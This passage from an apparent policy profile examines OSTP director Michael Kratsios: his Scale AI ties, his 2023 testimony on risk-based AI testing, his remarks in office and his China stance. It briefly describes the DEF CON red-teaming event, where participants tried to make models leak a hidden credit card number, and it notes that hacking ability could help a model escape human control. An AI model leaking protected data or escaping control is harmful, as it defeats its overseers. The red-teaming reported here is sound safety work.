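Klein could be added to that list, since he disclosed an internship at Scale from 2021 to 2025, almost exactly the years Kratsios was there. Two former Scale people have now held top technology posts at OSTP. It isn't clear whether Kratsios had any part in hiring Klein, at Scale or for the government. An internship is also a much smaller tie than an executive's pay and shares.

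Kratsios's defenders reply that the government needs people who have seen how AI companies work. Private companies build most of the leading models, and an official who has sold AI systems to the Army should be better able to judge a vendor's promises. They argue that ethics rules let the public benefit from that experience without the conflicts of interest. When Schatz asked how he would keep federal research independent of officials' financial interests, Kratsios said he would "uphold conflict-of-interest guidelines".

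The rules seem to have worked in one important respect, because his latest report shows no remaining Scale equity. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) also found OSTP's ethics office in reasonable order. In its sample of confidential disclosures, all of those from new staff were on time, as were 87% of the annual ones. But the sample covered only staff who file confidentially, so it doesn't show how well anyone checked the director.

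The critics have a stronger case about what the rules don't cover. Selling shares doesn't change an official's friendships or view of the industry, and an official recused from Scale's contracts can still shape policies that affect every AI company. Kratsios may also want to work in the industry again. But the Revolving Door Project's profile doesn't identify any decision in which he favored Scale, and he held much the same views on AI regulation before the company paid him.

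## What AI policy has he argued for, at Scale and in office?

Kratsios gave his fullest public account of AI policy on October 18, 2023, when he testified to two House science subcommittees as Scale's managing director. Congress was debating whether AI needed laws of its own, and he argued that the government should mostly build on the laws, guidance and agencies it already had.

### The 2023 testimony

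Citing the study by Lawrence, Cui and Ho, Kratsios began by saying that the government had met fewer than 40% of the AI requirements they checked. He also complained that the White House budget office had yet to publish required guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. Before passing new laws, he said, policymakers should make sure agencies were carrying out existing ones.

He slightly overstated the finding, because the researchers had counted only the steps they could verify. His own administration was also responsible for some of the delay. His argument still has some merit, since a new law does little if agencies ignore it. But Congress could have addressed the causes, such as a shortage of expertise, while it wrote new rules.

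He wanted any new rules to be sector-specific and risk-based. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would test AI for medical diagnosis strictly, because a wrong answer could hurt a patient, while an algorithm that recommends movies would need much less checking. He quoted the 2020 budget office guidance, which took this approach, and called it "fair and appropriate".

He put more weight than before on test and evaluation. He pointed out that nearly every industry tests its products before selling them, and argued that AI rules should rest on good tests too. He admitted that standards for testing were still "a technical work in progress". Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum were working on them, and Scale had recently published a method that combined automated scoring with human judgment.

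Kratsios also suggested in his testimony that the Energy Department could be the "natural home" for government work on frontier risk, meaning the dangers of the most advanced models, because its national laboratories have supercomputers and experts in many sciences. He asked Congress to establish and fund the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power, datasets and teaching materials. He also wanted the US to lead in standards organizations and keep working through the G7, the G20 and the OECD, so that authoritarian governments would not set the rules.

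### The DEF CON event

His main example of testing was a red-teaming event in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. More than two thousand people tried to make eight leading language models misbehave, using a platform Scale had built. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt challenges such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Kratsios credited the Biden administration for supporting the event.

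He said the event demonstrated the "critical role" of testing in making AI safe to deploy. It did show that rival developers would let outsiders attack their models side by side. But people with less than an hour each will mostly find shallow failures, so the event was a poor guide to whether a model could help a trained chemist make a weapon. It also doesn't fit well with the rest of his argument, because the participants attacked general-purpose chatbots, not a diagnostic tool or a driving system, and many of the failures they were looking for fall outside any one regulator's field.

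### Who would gain from more testing?

Scale would have gained from Kratsios's proposals. By his account, it fine-tuned, red-teamed or evaluated nearly all of the leading language models, so rules that required testing would probably have brought it more work like its later Pentagon testing contract. Scale also sold high-quality training data, which he called "the bedrock" of responsible AI when he asked for the research resource. A company that helps train a model may be a poor judge of it, and he did not propose a way to separate the two jobs.

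In his defense, he told the subcommittees that he worked for Scale and named several of its customers. He had backed sector-specific rules before he joined, though he emphasized testing less then. His suggestion about the Energy Department also didn't obviously help Scale, since government laboratories that tested frontier models could have taken work from it. People with no commercial interest in testing wanted more of it too. Senator Cantwell, who pressed him hardest about Scale's workers, had introduced a bill to develop standards and testing for the most advanced models.

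### Risks that belong to no sector

Sector rules work best when a product has one use. The FDA can check whether a diagnostic tool misses tumors, but a large language model may write code, give medical advice and explain chemistry. If it can also find security holes in software, the danger begins when the developer releases it or someone steals it, which may happen before any sector regulator has examined it.

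The laboratory proposal was a partial answer, because the laboratories could have assessed a model before anyone decided how to use it. But Kratsios didn't say whether developers would have to submit their models, or what should happen if a laboratory found one dangerous. Less than two weeks after he testified, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

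General rules have their own problems, since a single standard could easily be too strict for movie recommendations and too weak for hospitals. In a Milken Institute interview, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios* (2026), Kratsios said that one law for all AI "kind of falls apart" and that Europe's attempt hadn't gone well. He added that criminal law already applies to people who commit crimes with a chatbot. This is a good answer for fraud but a much weaker one for a biological attack, because punishing the attacker afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

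### Testing and standards in office

After his 2025 confirmation hearing, Cantwell asked whether he supported standards and testing for the most advanced models. In his written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, he said he generally did, "without imposing excessive regulatory burdens". He told Senator John Hickenlooper that people would not adopt AI systems they didn't trust, and he promised more technical standards and "non-regulatory guidance". He saw no inherent tradeoff between innovation and security.

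He was vaguer about what companies must do. Senator Edward Markey asked whether they were obliged to test their algorithms for discrimination before release and to monitor them afterwards. To both questions, Kratsios replied that testing and evaluation were "key components of any AI strategy" and left the rest to the administration's upcoming AI Action Plan. This was a retreat from his 2023 statement that regulators should test riskier AI more stringently, although nominees often avoid commitments.

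Senator Gary Peters asked Kratsios how he would decide which government uses of AI were "high impact". Kratsios suggested looking at how many people or resources a problem affects, how large the benefit would be, and whether the project was feasible and fit the agency's mission. These criteria are sensible for choosing projects, but they leave out possible harm, which determined how much testing a system needed under his 2023 approach.

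The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed its introduction. Two weeks later, in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), Kratsios described the plan as an effort to keep the US in the lead and make it "the global partner of choice".

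The plan included much of what he had asked for in 2023. It supported the science of AI evaluation, a permanent National AI Research Resource, and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. However, it assigned the lead on those tests to a center in the Commerce Department, not to the Energy Department.

The plan also suited Scale, which sold model testing, data preparation and AI tools for the military, all areas the plan promoted. But many other companies sold the same things, and the White House received more than 10,000 public comments while drafting it. Kratsios had held several of these views before he joined Scale. We therefore can't tell from the overlap whether the company influenced the plan.

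In his May 2026 Milken Institute interview, Kratsios discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software and whose release the company had limited. He saw a chance to find and patch holes in government systems before attackers found them. He also said the government needed the capacity to test models for cyber, biological and nuclear dangers, because later models might be strong in any of those areas.

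This is close to his 2023 position on frontier risk, and in effect he accepts that sector regulators can't do the whole job. He still wanted the FDA to regulate medical AI and the aviation regulator to handle commercial drones. In the interview, he did not propose giving the government power to stop a release, so Anthropic would still have decided whether to release Mythos.

The Energy Department got a large role in research instead. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, whose main purpose is to speed up scientific discovery. The department is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can build AI models for science. Kratsios had praised the same laboratories to Congress two years earlier, both for research and for assessing risk.

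### One national law

State laws have become a major concern for him in office, though they didn't come up in his 2023 written testimony. In spring 2026, the White House sent Congress a proposed national framework for AI. Kratsios told the Milken Institute that the framework would require companies to give parents tools to control what their children see and how AI interacts with them. It would also build up the government's capacity to evaluate models and replace a "patchwork" of state laws with one federal law.

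He argued that the patchwork helps the largest companies, which can hire lawyers to comply with fifty sets of rules, and hurts startups, which can't. Compliance costs tend to weigh more on small firms. But OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws in its comments on the Action Plan, so at least one large developer didn't see the patchwork as an advantage. A state law can also protect people while Congress does nothing. Kratsios said he hoped Congress would pass the framework in 2026, though he acknowledged how hard it is to pass anything.

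He presented the framework as a way to fill gaps that no single agency covers, such as children's use of chatbots, after checking what existing law already does. It departs only partly from sector-specific regulation, but it means he now accepts some AI rules that apply across sectors, as long as they are federal.

### From the OECD to the United Nations

His language about risk has changed more than his proposals have. In 2023 he told Congress that the Biden administration had "continued work on AI", and he listed its AI Bill of Rights, its voluntary agreements with companies and its risk management framework. But in April 2025, in his first public remarks after the Senate confirmed him, he accused that administration of leading with a "spirit of fear" (Mathews, 2025, *Trump's tech and science policy chief says Biden led with 'spirit of fear'*).

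On September 24, 2025, he told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted by Axios. According to the UN transcript, he said that overregulation would stifle innovation and make governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also grouped "so-called existential risk" with social equity and climate catastrophism as ideological fixations. The Washington think tank CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* connects the administration's opposition to global rules with its doubts about risks on an existential scale.

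This is compatible with his earlier support for the OECD, whose AI principles are not binding and whose members don't include China or Russia. He also still supported technical standards. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (February 2026), he announced an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. But he had told Congress in 2023 that America should work through international forums so that its values shaped AI, and at the summit in New Delhi he criticized such forums for "a general atmosphere of fear".

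His dismissal of existential risk is harder to reconcile with his interest in frontier risk. He seems to separate concrete dangers, such as a model that can break into computers, from "speculative risks" such as humans losing control of AI. The government can test for the first kind today. But a model's ability to break into computers could also help it escape human control, so the distinction isn't very clear.

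The Security Council discussed AI again on September 23, 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to it. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that both asked for international safeguards and that Amodei wanted common testing standards. Speaking for the US, Kratsios replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to set up new global governance.

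That is his clearest statement on slowing AI down. In it, he rejects a pause but leaves open whether he would accept narrower limits, such as delaying one model after it fails a test. His argument that slowing down would mean losing AI's benefits is also stronger against a long halt than against common testing standards, which he had asked the US to help write in 2023.

### China, from Scale to the White House

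Kratsios listed three articles from his Scale years for the Senate Commerce Committee, all about China. The 2022 article, about state and local governments buying banned Chinese technology, came out a week after Fox News covered a report that found hundreds of these governments vulnerable to Chinese espionage. A federal ban leaves a large gap if a city or school district can install the same equipment.

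In "End the STA: Stop Helping China Steal", published on August 22, 2023, he opposed renewing a 1979 US–China science and technology agreement that was about to expire. Supporters replied that the cooperation had also benefited American researchers, for instance in work on influenza. The Biden administration extended the agreement and signed a narrower version in December 2024. Kratsios's third article, from September 2023, warned of a Chinese security threat at American ports. The day after his House testimony that October, he told Fox Business that the US had to act "very carefully" to keep China from stealing its AI strategy.

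He has continued this argument in office. In New Delhi, Kratsios hinted that foreign competitors' AI breakthroughs often drew on American work, and in an April 2026 memorandum he directly addressed Chinese copying of American models. The main technique at issue is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

The larger change is that he now also promotes American AI abroad. He defines winning the AI race as "adoption, adoption, adoption", and he told the Milken Institute that developing countries should be "reliant on the American tech stack", meaning its chips, data centers, models and software. In New Delhi, he promised foreign buyers independence, saying they would own their infrastructure and keep sensitive data within their borders. He also announced new financing programs and a volunteer corps to help poorer countries use AI.

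These two messages conflict. His 2022 article was about the danger of depending on a rival's technology, and a foreign government could reasonably apply the same caution to American suppliers. Kratsios answers that American companies offer better security and less risk of hidden access. That may persuade an ally, but buyers would have to trust Washington as well as the companies.

### His position at the end of 2026

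Kratsios has spent much of 2026 on broader science policy. In July he submitted to the president the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), a strategy for American science. IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026) reports that he called AI a "magical technology" whose benefits depend on whether ordinary Americans, especially young people, can understand and use it.

In October, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Kratsios for the New York Times. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, summarizes Kratsios's argument that scientific progress is slowing, that private companies should play a larger part, and that researchers must adapt to AI to stay relevant. Kratsios also wanted more accountability for public research money and complained that too much health research funding goes to late-career scientists.

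Donovan doubts that science is slowing, and argues that Kratsios's remedy would be odd even if it were. Private sources already fund about three-quarters of American research and development, and businesses fund a third of basic research, up from 19% in 2000. Any slowdown has therefore happened while industry's role was growing. Donovan also disputes the idea that government traditionally paid for basic research and left companies to commercialize it, since much federal money has gone to developing technology. Kratsios gave Congress the same simplified history in 2023.

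The interview came just after Trump gave other officials a larger role in AI policy. On October 2, Digital Journal's *Trump expected to name intel chief Clayton as AI czar* (2026) carried reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would probably be chosen to lead on AI. Two days later, Trump named Clayton and three others to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* that Clayton would be chair, with the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office as vice chairs.

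Kratsios was not one of the four leaders. The force's job includes coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, which leaves some room for OSTP's work on research and technical policy. But the force and OSTP both coordinate other agencies, and it isn't clear who would prevail if Clayton and Kratsios disagreed about testing or regulation.

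Neither the Super Intelligence Force nor OSTP has much formal power over the rest of the government. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. OSTP has a basis in law, but it doesn't control agency budgets. Kratsios told the Milken Institute that he works mainly through national strategies and an annual memo, written with the budget director, that sets priorities for about $200 billion in federal research spending.
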